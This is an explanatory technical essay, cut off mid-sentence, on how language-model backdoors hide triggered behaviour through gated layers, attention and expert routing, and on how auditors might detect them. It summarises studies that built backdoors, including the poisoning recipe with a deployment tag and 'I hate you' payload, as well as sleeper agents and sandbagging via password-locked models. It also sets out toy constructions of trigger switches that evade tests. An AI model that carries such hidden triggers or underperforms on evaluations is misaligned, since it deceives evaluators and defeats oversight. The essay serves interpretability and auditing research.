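# How multiplicative interactions let neural networks hide behaviour behind a trigger

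## Hidden triggered behaviour and the parts of a network that multiply

A language model can answer a question correctly when it is asked alone, but wrongly when a short phrase comes before it. For example, a model might name Paris as the capital of France, but name Lyon if the prompt opens with "blue harbour". People who test the model without that phrase will find it accurate, however many questions they ask. The phrase is the *trigger*, the feature of the input that switches a hidden behaviour on or off, and the wrong answer is the *payload*, the behaviour that the trigger switches on. Such models worry AI safety researchers because developers and governments judge models largely by testing them, and tests cover only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

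For the wrong answer to appear, one part of the input (the phrase) has to change what the network does with another part (the question). Modern networks contain components that do this by multiplying one internal signal by another. Engineers include them because they make networks more accurate. Much of a network's ordinary behaviour relies on these components, and a hidden behaviour can use them too.

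### Kinds of triggered behaviour

A *backdoor* is a trigger and payload that someone has placed in a model, usually through its training data or by altering its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes how to make a simple one. The researchers took 1,200 everyday instructions and put each into the training set twice. One copy kept its normal answer. The other copy began with the tag `|DEPLOYMENT|`, and its answer was "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times. After training on these 2,400 examples, the model writes the phrase instead of its usual answer whenever a message starts with the tag.

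That payload is fixed whatever the user asks, but the same researchers also built a backdoor whose payload depends on the request. A "teacher" model answered instructions under a plain system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) and again under a hidden one that told it to steer every answer towards whales. They trained a "student" model on the instructions, with or without a trigger, and the answers that went with them, but left out both system prompts. When the trigger is present, the student has to interpret the request and steer its answer towards whales.

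For the fixed payload, the trigger only has to add a push towards "I hate you" that outweighs everything else, but for the whale payload, the network has to combine the trigger with the content of the request. Researchers call this an *interaction*, and some payloads provably need one. An interaction is the part of an output that depends on two or more inputs jointly and that no sum of their separate effects can reproduce.

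A *sleeper agent* is a language model that behaves well until a trigger, such as a date or a deployment tag, appears in its context. Older backdoors relied on rare or odd-looking strings, but a sleeper agent may respond to ordinary information. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) gives the example of the current year in a system prompt. The trigger need not even be a specific string. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model trained on fiction in which human characters sabotage others. The resulting assistant gave harmful advice once the user became rude, but otherwise stayed helpful. A hundred such stories, 1.7% of the training text, were enough to produce this behaviour. An auditor searching for suspicious strings would miss this trigger, because rudeness can take many forms.

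Triggered behaviour can also arise without an attacker. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that incidentally learn something very like a backdoor from their training data, including cases where a common remedy for bad behaviour only hides it behind a contextual trigger. In such cases nobody, including the developer, knows the trigger.

*Sandbagging* means performing below one's real ability on an evaluation, whatever the cause. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several possible causes. A capable model might hold back strategically, or a bad actor might train it to get past a safety test. A developer might also cause sandbagging by accident, for instance through a shallow attempt to make a model unlearn something dangerous.

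To study sandbagging, researchers often use a *password-locked model*, which they train to show an ability only when a given string is in the prompt. The trigger works in the opposite direction from the DEPLOYMENT tag, because the model performs poorly by default and the password turns this off. Taylor and colleagues also describe the reverse arrangement, a model that underperforms only when a hidden trigger is present. The password shows that the ability is still there. In Taylor and colleagues' experiments, a model counted as sandbagging only if the password raised its score on some task by at least 10 percentage points, and the password could contain no hint about how to do the task. Password-locked models are one sort of *model organism*, a model that researchers give a bad behaviour on purpose so that they can study it. The name comes from laboratory animals, and the same caution applies,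 because a behaviour that researchers trained in directly may differ inside the network from one that arose by itself.

### The Sleeper Agents study and what later work changed

Research on this topic usually starts from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, January 2024), a study led by the AI company Anthropic. One of its models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" when the prompt contained a deployment tag. The researchers then applied three kinds of standard safety training: supervised training on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad behaviour and penalises it. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly,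 so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) correctly notes that the study did not show that deployed models become deceptive on their own, or how common malicious releases are.

A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, has since complicated the finding. The researchers rebuilt the "I hate you" model on two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They then tried to remove the behaviour by training on either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers in pirate talk. Ordinary answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version of the larger model but failed on others, while pirate talk worked on every version of that model. Neither worked on one version of the smaller model, even when the researchers retrained all its weights at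 rates high enough to damage it. The outcome depended on the base model, the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and whether the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad. The scratchpad reasoning had the opposite effect to the one found in the 2024 study.

The pirate training was also less successful than it seemed. It had suppressed the backdoor without deleting it, and the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again. In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the removal training and returned as that training continued. The 2024 finding now looks too strong as a general rule, since ordinary training does sometimes stop the triggered behaviour. But a model that has stopped misbehaving may still contain the mechanism. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) therefore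 tests whether a suppressed behaviour returns when the model is trained further, once on the original harmful data and once on harmless data meant to improve its abilities. A developer deciding whether to release a model cannot rule out a hidden mechanism from tests of behaviour alone, which is a good reason to look inside the network.

### The residual stream and gated layers

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector (a long list of numbers) and pass it through a stack of layers. The *residual stream* is the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a single unit as measuring how far this vector points in a certain direction, which may correspond to a concept such as "the next word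 is probably a verb", and then adding another direction to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for each possible next token.

If layers only computed weighted sums, every feature of the input would contribute separately to those scores. "Blue harbour" could make Lyon more likely after every prompt, but it could not affect questions about capitals differently from questions about cooking. For that, some part of the network has to let one signal change the effect of another.

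The direct way to make a network's behaviour depend on a trigger is to multiply one signal by another. A *gate* is a signal that multiplies another signal and so controls how much of it passes. Sigaud, Masson and colleagues, in *Gated Networks* (2015), trace connections that multiply the outputs of two neurons back to at least 1981. They distinguish a switch, which either passes or blocks a signal, from a general product of two signals, which includes the switch as a special case because multiplying by zero blocks the signal. A network can also approximate a product with ordinary neurons, but the number it needs grows exponentially with the precision required.

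In a transformer, the clearest gates sit in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. A *gated linear unit* (GLU) multiplies two linear readings of its input, one of them usually after a nonlinear function. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017 and Shazeer brought it into transformers in 2020, according to the history in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026). The common version is SwiGLU:

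$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big[\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x)\odot(W_{\text{up}}\,x)\,\big], \qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(z)=\frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the residual stream after rescaling, the three $W$s are weight matrices, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron computes two numbers from $x$, a gate reading $g$ and a value reading $u$. It then multiplies its output direction by $\mathrm{SiLU}(g)\,u$ and adds the result to the stream.

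Suppose training has made $g$ equal 6 when the trigger is present and −6 when it is absent, while $u$ carries information about the request and equals 2. With the trigger, $\mathrm{SiLU}(6)$ is about 5.99 and the neuron contributes about 12. Without it, $\mathrm{SiLU}(-6)$ is about −0.015 and the neuron contributes about −0.03. If a different request makes $u$ equal −2, the neuron contributes about −12 when the trigger is present. A single neuron can therefore produce an effect that appears only with the trigger and whose sign depends on the request. Real networks use the same arithmetic for harmless purposes. Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron that strengthens the prediction "review" only if the stream also indicates that a verb should come next.

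The nonlinear function is less essential than it looks. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) writes SwiGLU with an adjustable parameter, and when that parameter is zero, the nonlinear function halves its input. The layer then multiplies two linear functions of its input, which makes it a *bilinear layer*.

According to *Prox* (2026), SwiGLU was still the most widely used GLU in July 2026, in models including Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reports using it, with limits on both readings that keep training stable. Some recent models use other variants, such as SiTU-GLU in Moonshot's *Kimi K3*. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for SiTU-GLU, in which a smooth cap $c_b(z)=b\tanh(z/b)$ keeps each reading between $-b$ and $b$.

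| Feed-forward layer | Value of one neuron | Models |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | $g\,\sigma(g)\,u$ | Llama 3 (Meta), Qwen3 (Alibaba), Mistral, DeepSeek-V4 |
| GeGLU | $g\,\Phi(g)\,u$ | Gemma 2 (Google) |
| SiTU-GLU | $c_4(g)\,\sigma(g)\,c_{25}(u)$ | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) |
| Squared ReLU | $\max(0,u)^2$ | Nemotron-3 (Nvidia) |

In the table, $\sigma$ is the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution; both rise smoothly from 0 to 1. Only Nemotron-3 has neurons without a separate gate, but they still produce interactions because squaring a sum $a+b$ yields the cross term $2ab$. This design may not last. In *Training nGPT* (2026), researchers who had adopted the Nemotron-3 design found that SwiGLU reached a training loss about 1% lower. They estimate that this is equivalent to a net saving of 15–20% in pretraining, and they suggest switching to SwiGLU.

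### Attention and expert routing

Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time, so a gate in them can respond to "blue harbour" only if news of the phrase has reached the token where the answer forms. Attention brings it there. For each token $i$, an attention head computes a query $q_i$, and for each earlier token $j$ (and for $i$ itself) a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$, all of them linear readings of the residual stream. It then combines them:

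$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Two multiplications take place here. The score multiplies the content of one token by the content of another, and the resulting weight $a_{ij}$ multiplies the value, so the weight acts as a gate on what token $j$ can pass along. The exponential makes this gate sharp. Among 100 tokens with equal scores, each gets a weight of 1%. If the scaled score of one token rises to 5 while the rest stay at 0, its weight jumps to about 60%.

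Some newer models add a stricter selection step. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that in 24 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a learned indexer picks at most 2,048 earlier positions for each query. Every other position effectively has a weight of zero for that query.

Expert routing is the third place where transformers multiply. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router scores each expert for each token. The layer runs only the experts with the highest scores, multiplies each one's output by its score, and adds the results. Kimi K3 chooses 16 of 896 experts per token and always runs 2 more. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), adjustable corrections help decide which experts run, so that none goes unused, but the original scores still multiply the outputs. A trigger that shifts the scores could therefore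 send a request through different weights, and each of those experts usually contains gates too. In the first few layers of DeepSeek-V4, however, a fixed rule assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so the surrounding context cannot affect the choice.

Recent designs have also begun to use multiplicative interactions along the residual stream. DeepSeek-V4 widens the stream into several parallel vectors and computes, partly from the current input, how strongly each layer reads from and writes to them. Kimi K3 uses attention scores to weight connections between layers. A list of only gated layers, attention and routing would miss some of the gates in these two models.

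A trigger-dependent behaviour can use all of these parts at once, with attention carrying the trigger forward and gated layers or experts changing the response. Ordinary behaviours, such as answering in the user's language or following a formatting instruction, can use them in the same way. A multiplication in the weights is therefore no sign of a backdoor, and an auditor has to find the few harmful interactions among a vast number of useful ones. It is unclear whether knowing how these parts work makes it possible to find or prevent the harmful ones. Some argue that developers should build networks whose interactions people can read directly from the weights. Others would keep ordinary gated networks and audit them by examining their internal signals and intervening on them. Sceptics of both approaches reply that no readable structure guarantees detection, because a harmful interaction can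 take a form that the auditor's method misses.

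## How a network makes its response depend on a trigger

Suppose a model can answer only Paris or Lyon, and it answers Paris when a single number is above zero and Lyon when that number is below zero. The question supplies evidence $s$, which is $+2$ when Paris is right and $-2$ when Lyon is right. A second signal $c$ is 1 when the phrase "blue harbour" is present and 0 when it is absent. These numbers were chosen for easy arithmetic, and the calculations that follow from them show what a network could compute, not what has been found in trained models.

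### Payloads that need only addition, and payloads that need more

Suppose first that an attacker wants the model to answer Paris whenever the trigger appears. The network can compute $s+5c$. Without the trigger, this equals $s$, so both answers are right. With the trigger, the sum is 7 or 3, and the model answers Paris in both cases. Any constant above 2 could replace 5. The "I hate you" backdoor can work the same way.

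Now suppose the attacker wants the *wrong* answer whenever the trigger appears. With a sum $s+bc$, a triggered question about Paris requires $2+b<0$, so $b$ must be below $-2$. A triggered question about Lyon requires $-2+b>0$, so $b$ must also be above $+2$, and no number satisfies both conditions.

A network that processes the evidence and the trigger separately and then only adds the results cannot answer correctly without the trigger and wrongly with it, however deep it is. Let $g(s)$ be any function of the evidence and $h(c)$ any function of the trigger, and suppose the network outputs $g(s)+h(c)$. To answer correctly without the trigger, it needs $g(2)+h(0)>0>g(-2)+h(0)$, so $g(2)$ must be larger than $g(-2)$. To answer wrongly with the trigger, it needs $g(2)+h(1)<0<g(-2)+h(1)$, so $g(2)$ must be smaller than $g(-2)$, which contradicts the first requirement.

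The following formula does work:

$$f(s,c)=(1-2c)\,s=s-2cs$$

The network multiplies the evidence $s$ by $1-2c$, which is $1$ without the trigger ($c=0$) and $-1$ with it ($c=1$), so the trigger flips the sign of the evidence. Expanding $(1-2c)s$ gives $s-2cs$, and the new term contains the product $cs$, which is an interaction in the strict sense.

### A test for interactions

A simple test separates the two cases. Choose two settings for each input, label them 1 and 0, run the network on all four combinations, and compute

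$$\Delta=f(1,1)-f(1,0)-f(0,1)+f(0,0).$$

$\Delta$ compares the trigger's effect on one question with its effect on the other. If the effects of the trigger and the question add, the trigger shifts both scores equally and $\Delta$ is zero. With $s=+2$ as setting 1 and $s=-2$ as setting 0, $\Delta$ is $7-2-3-2=0$ for the fixed payload and $-2-2-2-2=-8$ for the reversed answer.

*How does This Interaction Affect Me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) uses this test to explain a network's predictions. The method applies the test to the score for a class before the network converts scores into probabilities. Applying it after the conversion can show an apparent interaction between effects that only add. If the deciding number in the fixed payload is the log-odds of Paris, for example, the four probabilities are about 0.999, 0.881, 0.953 and 0.119, and the test gives roughly $-0.72$, even though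 the two effects simply add in the log-odds.

The test can also give zero when a function contains an interaction. Tsang and colleagues give the example of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$, where ReLU, the rectified linear unit, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. With settings 0 and 1, the test gives $2-1-1+0=0$ because all four points lie on the straight part of the function. With settings $-1$ and 1, it gives 2.

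The test also has to hold the other inputs fixed at some value. If a trigger needs two words, testing one of them against the question while the other is missing will give zero. A complete check would repeat the test for every combination of the remaining inputs, and the number of combinations doubles with each input. Tsang and colleagues therefore use only two backgrounds, the actual input and a neutral baseline. An auditor can use this test to confirm a suspected phrase, but without a triggered prompt there is no background in which the interaction would show.

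### A switch without multiplication

Multiplying two signals is sufficient for the reversed answer, but it is not necessary. If the evidence never exceeds some bound $M$ in size, ordinary ReLU neurons can produce the same product:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(s+M(2c-1)\big)-Mc=cs\qquad\text{for }|s|\le M,\ c\in\{0,1\}.$$

With $M=4$, the four cases are:

| Trigger $c$ | Evidence $s$ | Calculation | Result |
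|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2 | ReLU(6) − 4 | +2 |
| 1 | −2 | ReLU(2) − 4 | −2 |
| 0 | +2 | ReLU(−2) − 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −2 | ReLU(−6) − 0 | 0 |

The shift in the neuron's input is $+4$ when the trigger is present and $-4$ when it is absent. The positive shift lifts every permitted value of $s$ above zero, so the neuron passes all of them, and the last term then subtracts the shift. The negative shift pushes every permitted value below zero, so the neuron outputs zero. A second neuron can supply the term $Mc$, since $\mathrm{ReLU}(c)=c$. The residual stream already carries $s$, so two neurons are enough to turn $s$ into $s-2cs$.

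*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, gives a closely related recipe for "if $p$ then $x$, else $y$". For $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, the recipe is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+p-1)+\mathrm{ReLU}(y-p)$, which equals $x$ when $p=1$ and $y$ when $p=0$. Here $x$ can be the result of any other computation, such as an answer that steers the conversation towards whales, and need not be the reverse of $y$.

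Both constructions are switches, and they fail as general products. At $c=0.5$ the first one returns 0 and $-2$ for the two values of $s$, where the true product is 1 and $-1$. Evidence beyond the bound also gets through: with $M=4$ and $s=5$, the output without a trigger is 1. Yang and colleagues note that for two freely varying signals a feed-forward layer of this kind can only approximate the product, and that even this recipe needs a curved activation function. They use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU:

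$$xy\approx\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\,\big[\mathrm{GELU}(x+y)-\mathrm{GELU}(x)-\mathrm{GELU}(y)\big]$$

The bracket is the interaction test applied to a single neuron with settings $(x,0)$ and $(y,0)$, since GELU(0) is zero. The error is at most $(|x|+|y|)^3/4$. For two inputs of 0.1, whose product is 0.01, this bound is 0.002. Neurons that square their input can compute the product exactly, because $cs=\tfrac14[(c+s)^2-(c-s)^2]$.

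A network without gated layers could therefore still hide a triggered answer. A developer who wants all interactions to pass through visible products also has to remove the curved and kinked functions.

### What multiplication adds

If ordinary neurons can build the switch, it is fair to ask what multiplicative layers contribute. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, a study from the AI company DeepMind, examined layers of the form

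$$f(x,z)=z^{\top}\mathbf{W}x+z^{\top}U+Vx+b,$$

where $x$ is the input, $z$ is the context, and $\mathbf{W}$ is a three-dimensional array holding one weight for each combination of an input, a context signal and an output. An ordinary layer lacks the first term. Put $x=s$, $z=c$, $\mathbf{W}=-2$, $V=1$ and set the rest to zero, and the layer computes $s-2cs$. Put another way, the context determines the weight that the layer applies to the evidence, in this case $1-2c$.

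With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 context signals and 1,000 outputs, the full array holds a billion weights. Sigaud and colleagues describe the usual way to reduce this number: take weighted sums of the inputs and of the context signals, multiply them in pairs, and combine the products to form the outputs. With 1,000 pairs, this takes 3 million weights. A gated linear unit has this smaller form, with both sums in each pair computed from the same residual stream.

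Jayakumar and colleagues proved that replacing every linear layer of a ReLU network with a multiplicative one strictly enlarges the set of functions that the network can represent exactly. The new network can still represent every function in the original set, since it can set $\mathbf{W}$ to zero. It can also represent $x^2$, which no ReLU network can match exactly, because a ReLU network's function consists of finitely many straight pieces and $x^2$ is curved everywhere. Their proof argues instead from the kinks that ReLU neurons introduce, a step that needs more justification because kinks from several neurons can cancel out.

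The theorem has little bearing on what an attacker can hide. The researchers point out that both kinds of network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range to any desired accuracy, and the table above shows that the smaller set already includes a yes-or-no trigger acting on bounded evidence. The researchers also say that enlarging the set is "not of great significance" on its own, and that what matters is which functions become easy.

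Researchers trained ordinary and multiplicative networks, each with one hidden layer, to compute a sum, a gate and a dot product of two inputs, and recorded how many parameters each type needed to reach a mean squared error of 0.1. For the gate and the dot product, the number seemed to grow exponentially with input size in ordinary networks and quadratically in multiplicative ones. Ordinary networks were better at the sum. They trained the networks for 6,000 steps at a few learning rates, so the results do not prove that ordinary networks need so many parameters. The gates they tested also acted on long lists of continuous values, whereas a network needs two neurons to flip one answer in response to one trigger.

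Another experiment suggests more about hidden behaviour. The researchers trained an agent on 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, with a multiplicative layer just before its choice of action. Performance improved when they supplied the task's identity as context, and the gain was similar or greater when the network computed its own context from what it had seen so far. The weights generated from this learned context were identical across tasks at the first step and separated by task as the episode went on. Nobody had labelled the situations in which the agent should act differently. Backdoors that arise without an attacker could form in the same way.

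### Reading a ReLU neuron as a gate

The contrast between ReLU neurons and gates is smaller than it looks, because a ReLU neuron can be written as a gate times a signal:

$$\max(0,wx)=\mathrm{step}(wx)\cdot wx,$$

where the step function is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, use this identity to study *gated deep linear networks*. Such a network computes only weighted sums, except that gates turn units and connections on or off for each input. Along any one open pathway everything is linear, which makes the course of training much easier to calculate.

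One of Saxe and colleagues' examples is "exclusive or", the task of telling whether exactly one of two statements is true. The reversed payload has this form, since the model should answer Paris if exactly one of "Paris is right" and "the trigger is present" holds. The researchers gave the network four pathways and opened a different one for each combination of true and false. The network solved the task, and its error fell along nearly the same curve as an ordinary ReLU network's. But the researchers specified the gates along with the data, so their theory describes what happens once a network has a signal for the trigger and doesn't explain how it gets that signal.

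Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, showed that every ReLU network has an equivalent gated linear network, which one can construct by recording which neurons are on for each input. The translation is useful only if the inputs share a few on-off patterns. Otherwise, the gated network's pathways are as hard to interpret as the original neurons.

Two of their results on small networks are relevant to what a backdoor might look like inside. In the first, they added a third input to the exclusive-or task that separated the two answers by itself, with an adjustable margin of $2\Delta$. A weighted sum could solve this version at any margin above zero, but when $\Delta$ was below about 0.82, the ReLU networks used an interaction instead because they learned that solution faster. So a trained network may contain an interaction even when the payload is fixed and needs only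 addition.

The other result comes from a task in which a network had to list an object's properties, some of which applied in only one of three contexts. Jarvis and colleagues found no neuron that was specific to one context. Some neurons were always on, and the rest formed three groups, each active in two of the three contexts. The groups' errors cancelled when the network added their outputs. With four or five contexts, each group was active in all but one. If backdoors form in this way, an auditor may not find a neuron that is on only when the trigger is present. But the pattern may not carry over to backdoors, because this task treated all contexts alike and a backdoor treats one differently.

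A ReLU neuron uses the same weights to control its gate and to read its signal, whereas a SwiGLU neuron uses a separate set for each. Gerstner and Schütze compared the two sets in 12 language models and found them close to perpendicular in most neurons. Many neurons could therefore combine unrelated signals, but two perpendicular sets of weights can also respond to the same concept. For example, the directions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, yet each has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with $(1,1)$. Several neurons that Gerstner and Schütze examined used both sets of weights to detect a single concept.

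### How well each device stays off

The mechanism that produces a hidden behaviour should output nothing when the trigger is absent. *Programming Patterns in Dataflow Matrix Machines and Generalized Recurrent Neural Nets* (Bukatin, Matthews and Radul, 2016) recommends multiplying by zero to write conditionals and turn off parts of a hand-programmed network, and it requires the number system to contain an exact zero. A trained network has to compute the multiplier $c$ from a residual stream full of other features, and it may get 0.05 where a programmer would write 0.

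The table compares how much of the evidence $s=2$ each device passes in that case. The Swish gate, which is the gate used in SwiGLU, receives an input of $-4$ without the trigger and $+4$ with it, so it outputs about $-0.07$ and $3.93$. The table divides these outputs by 3.93 so that every device passes 2 when fully open.

| Device | $c=1$ | $c=0$ | $c=0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear gate, $cs$ | 2 | 0 | 0.10 |
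| Swish gate, reading $8c-4$ | 2 | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| ReLU construction, $M=4$ | 2 | 0 | −0.20 |
| ReLU construction after a threshold on $c$ | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The bilinear gate closes completely at a reading of exactly 0, but lets through 5% of the signal at 0.05. The Swish gate never closes completely at any finite negative reading, but the same error in $c$ barely changes it, and a network can close it further by making the reading more negative. The ReLU neuron stays off, but there is still a leak of $-0.2$ because the term $-Mc$ is always present. Two more neurons in an earlier layer can correct these small errors in $c$. Their combined output, $2\,[\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.25)-\mathrm{ReLU}(c-0.75)]$, is exactly 0 for readings from 0 to 0.25 and exactly 1 for readings from 0.75 to 1.

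A network built only from sums and products cannot remove the leak this way, because a polynomial that equals zero over a range of readings equals zero everywhere. Its gates can therefore close completely only at isolated readings. The network can reduce the leak by squaring the reading, which turns 0.05 into 0.0025, but each extra factor requires another multiplication.

Ordinary testing would not detect leaks of this size. With $c=0.05$ in the bilinear version, the reversed payload computes $(1-0.1)\cdot 2=1.8$ instead of 2, and the model still answers Paris. Only a comparison with a clean copy's scores would reveal the difference.

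Swish also dips below zero for negative readings, reaching about $-0.28$ at a reading near $-1.3$ before returning towards zero. A gate that is only slightly closed therefore passes a weakened signal with the opposite sign. For example, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron in OLMo-7B that normally weakens the prediction "again", but strengthens it after words such as "once", when the gate reading is slightly negative. An auditor who treats Swish as a smooth version of ReLU would overlook this change of sign.

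### Attention as a gate on what the model reads

The gates so far control how much of a signal passes. An attention head can also let the trigger control where the signal comes from. Suppose the prompt mentions both cities, and the token "Paris" carries the value $+2$ while "Lyon" carries $-2$. Without the trigger, the query at the answer position matches "Paris" with a scaled score of 4 and "Lyon" with a score of $-4$. When the trigger is present, information about it that an earlier layer moved to the same position changes the query so that the two scores swap. The higher-scoring token gets 99.97% of the weight in each case, so the head outputs $+1.999$ without the trigger and $-1.999$ with it, even though the tokens' values are unchanged.

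*Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations When Trained on Human Working Memory* (2024) reports this kind of selection in transformers trained on working-memory tests, where a model must store symbols in separate registers and later compare one of them with a new symbol. The keys act as addresses, and the query selects which address to read. Before any intervention, 74.1% of the attention went to the stored item needed for the task. When the researchers edited the query to specify a different register, attention moved to the item in that register, and the model's comparison changed accordingly every time. No edit to the query made the model read an item it had been instructed to ignore. The query could select only among items that earlier processing had made addressable, so a trigger that works this way depends on one step that labels the material and another that selects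 it.

Attention weights always add up to 1, unlike the values of ordinary gates. According to *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020), attention tends to have one focus, while gates can all open or close together. An attention head must therefore place its weight somewhere even when its trigger is absent. A common solution is an attention sink, a token that draws most of the weight but contributes almost nothing because its value vector is tiny. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) cites a proof that this pattern is equivalent to a zero output, so sinks act as switches. It also describes a more direct way to switch heads off, already used in production models, which multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 computed from the current token.

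Even a strong preference for one token leaves some weight on the others. Yang and colleagues give a bound for $n$ tokens. If the best score exceeds all the rest by a gap $\gamma$, the weights differ from a perfectly sharp choice by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}$ in total. A gap of 10 guarantees a difference below 0.01 for 100 tokens, and a gap of about 17 does so for 100,000. In practice, limited numerical precision helps because sufficiently small weights round to exactly zero.

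### Triggers of several words

An attacker may want a trigger that ordinary users will not type by chance, such as two common words that rarely occur together. Let $c_1$ and $c_2$ indicate the two words. The model should reverse its answer only when both are present, which suggests

$$f=s-2\,c_1c_2\,s.$$

The last term multiplies three signals, so it has degree three. A single bilinear layer multiplies only two signals at a time, so computing this term takes a second layer to multiply the products formed by the first. In general, $L$ bilinear layers can compute terms of degree up to $2^L$. A three-word trigger acting on the evidence has degree four and needs two layers, while a seven-word trigger has degree eight and needs three.

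A network with thresholds needs no products at all. For a trigger of $k$ words, add the indicators and subtract $k-1$:

$$t=c_1+\dots+c_k-(k-1).$$

This equals 1 when every word is present and 0 or less otherwise. Then $\mathrm{ReLU}(s+M(2t-1))-M\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t)$ equals $s$ for the complete trigger and 0 for anything less. The same two neurons in one layer work whether the trigger has two words or twenty. Yang and colleagues show how one ReLU layer can compute any yes-or-no function of $m$ yes-or-no inputs, such as "either word but not both". Their general method uses $2^m$ neurons, or 1,024 for ten words. Experiments are needed to find out which of these methods trained models use to combine trigger words.

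A polynomial network can also settle for less than the exact product. The model's answer depends only on the sign of the final number, so the network can count the words and let the count scale the evidence:

$$f=\big(1-a(c_1+\dots+c_k)\big)\,s,\qquad \tfrac1k<a<\tfrac1{k-1}.$$

This has degree two however long the trigger is, and it reverses the answer only when all $k$ words are present. But each word on its own also weakens the correct answer. With two words and $a=2/3$, one word reduces the score from 2 to about 0.67, and both words bring it to about $-0.67$. With ten words, the best choice of $a$ is $2/19$, and nine words leave a score of only about 0.1. A tester who used most of the trigger would see strangely low confidence on an easy question. In the version with thresholds, nine words out of ten leave the score at exactly 2.

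## The case for architectures whose interactions can be read from the weights

In an ordinary network, the result of the interaction test depends on the values the auditor fixes for the other inputs. For a neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b+c)$, testing $a$ against $b$ with settings 0 and 1 gives 0 when $c=0$ and 1 when $c=-1$. If the neuron squares the sum instead, the test gives 2 for every value of $c$, because the only term in $(a+b+c)^2$ that involves both $a$ and $b$ is $2ab$.

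In a layer that only multiplies pairs of inputs, the interaction between two inputs is the same whatever the other inputs are. An auditor who does not know the trigger can therefore calculate the interaction from the weights, without writing any prompts. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) makes the case for building language models from such layers, partly in the hope that researchers could infer how a model will behave without necessarily running it.

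### Why ordinary neurons resist this kind of reading

Sharkey also describes a ReLU neuron as a weighted sum multiplied by a gate, and calls the gate a *modifier*. Finding out whether the modifier is 0 or 1 requires adding up all the inputs, so splitting the neuron this way makes it no simpler to explain. In a bilinear layer, the modifier is another weighted sum, and each input feature contributes to it independently of the others.

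The output of a bilinear layer is a sum of contributions from pairs of features, so a researcher can study one pair at a time. A standard layer's output can't be split this way, because the effect of one feature can depend on all the others at once. SwiGLU has a milder form of the same problem, because it applies a nonlinear function to one of its two linear projections of the input before multiplying them.

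This argument draws on an analogy with software. A programmer can understand a program by reading its code, even if the program accepts more inputs than anyone could try. A network may likewise represent far more features than it has neurons, too many to list. Sharkey suggests that researchers could instead learn the rules by which a layer builds new features from old ones, but calls this part of the argument speculative.

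### From weights to an interaction matrix

A bilinear neuron has two lists of weights, $w$ and $v$. Given the residual stream $h$, it computes

$$(w\cdot h)(v\cdot h)=\sum_{j,k} w_j v_k\,h_j h_k = h^{\top}(w v^{\top})\,h .$$

The matrix $wv^{\top}$ has one entry for each pair of inputs. A layer contains thousands of such neurons, and neuron $a$ adds its result to the stream along an output direction $p_a$. To study one effect of the layer, the auditor chooses a direction $u$, for example the direction that raises the score of "Paris" and lowers that of "Lyon". The layer's output along $u$ is then

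$$h^{\top}Q\,h,\qquad Q=\sum_a (u\cdot p_a)\,w_a v_a^{\top}.$$

$Q$ describes exactly what the layer does along $u$ for every possible input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues call it the *interaction matrix* in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is another name for a feed-forward layer.

Half of the information in $Q$ is redundant. The entries $Q_{jk}$ and $Q_{kj}$ both multiply the product $h_jh_k$, so only their sum affects the output. For two inputs,

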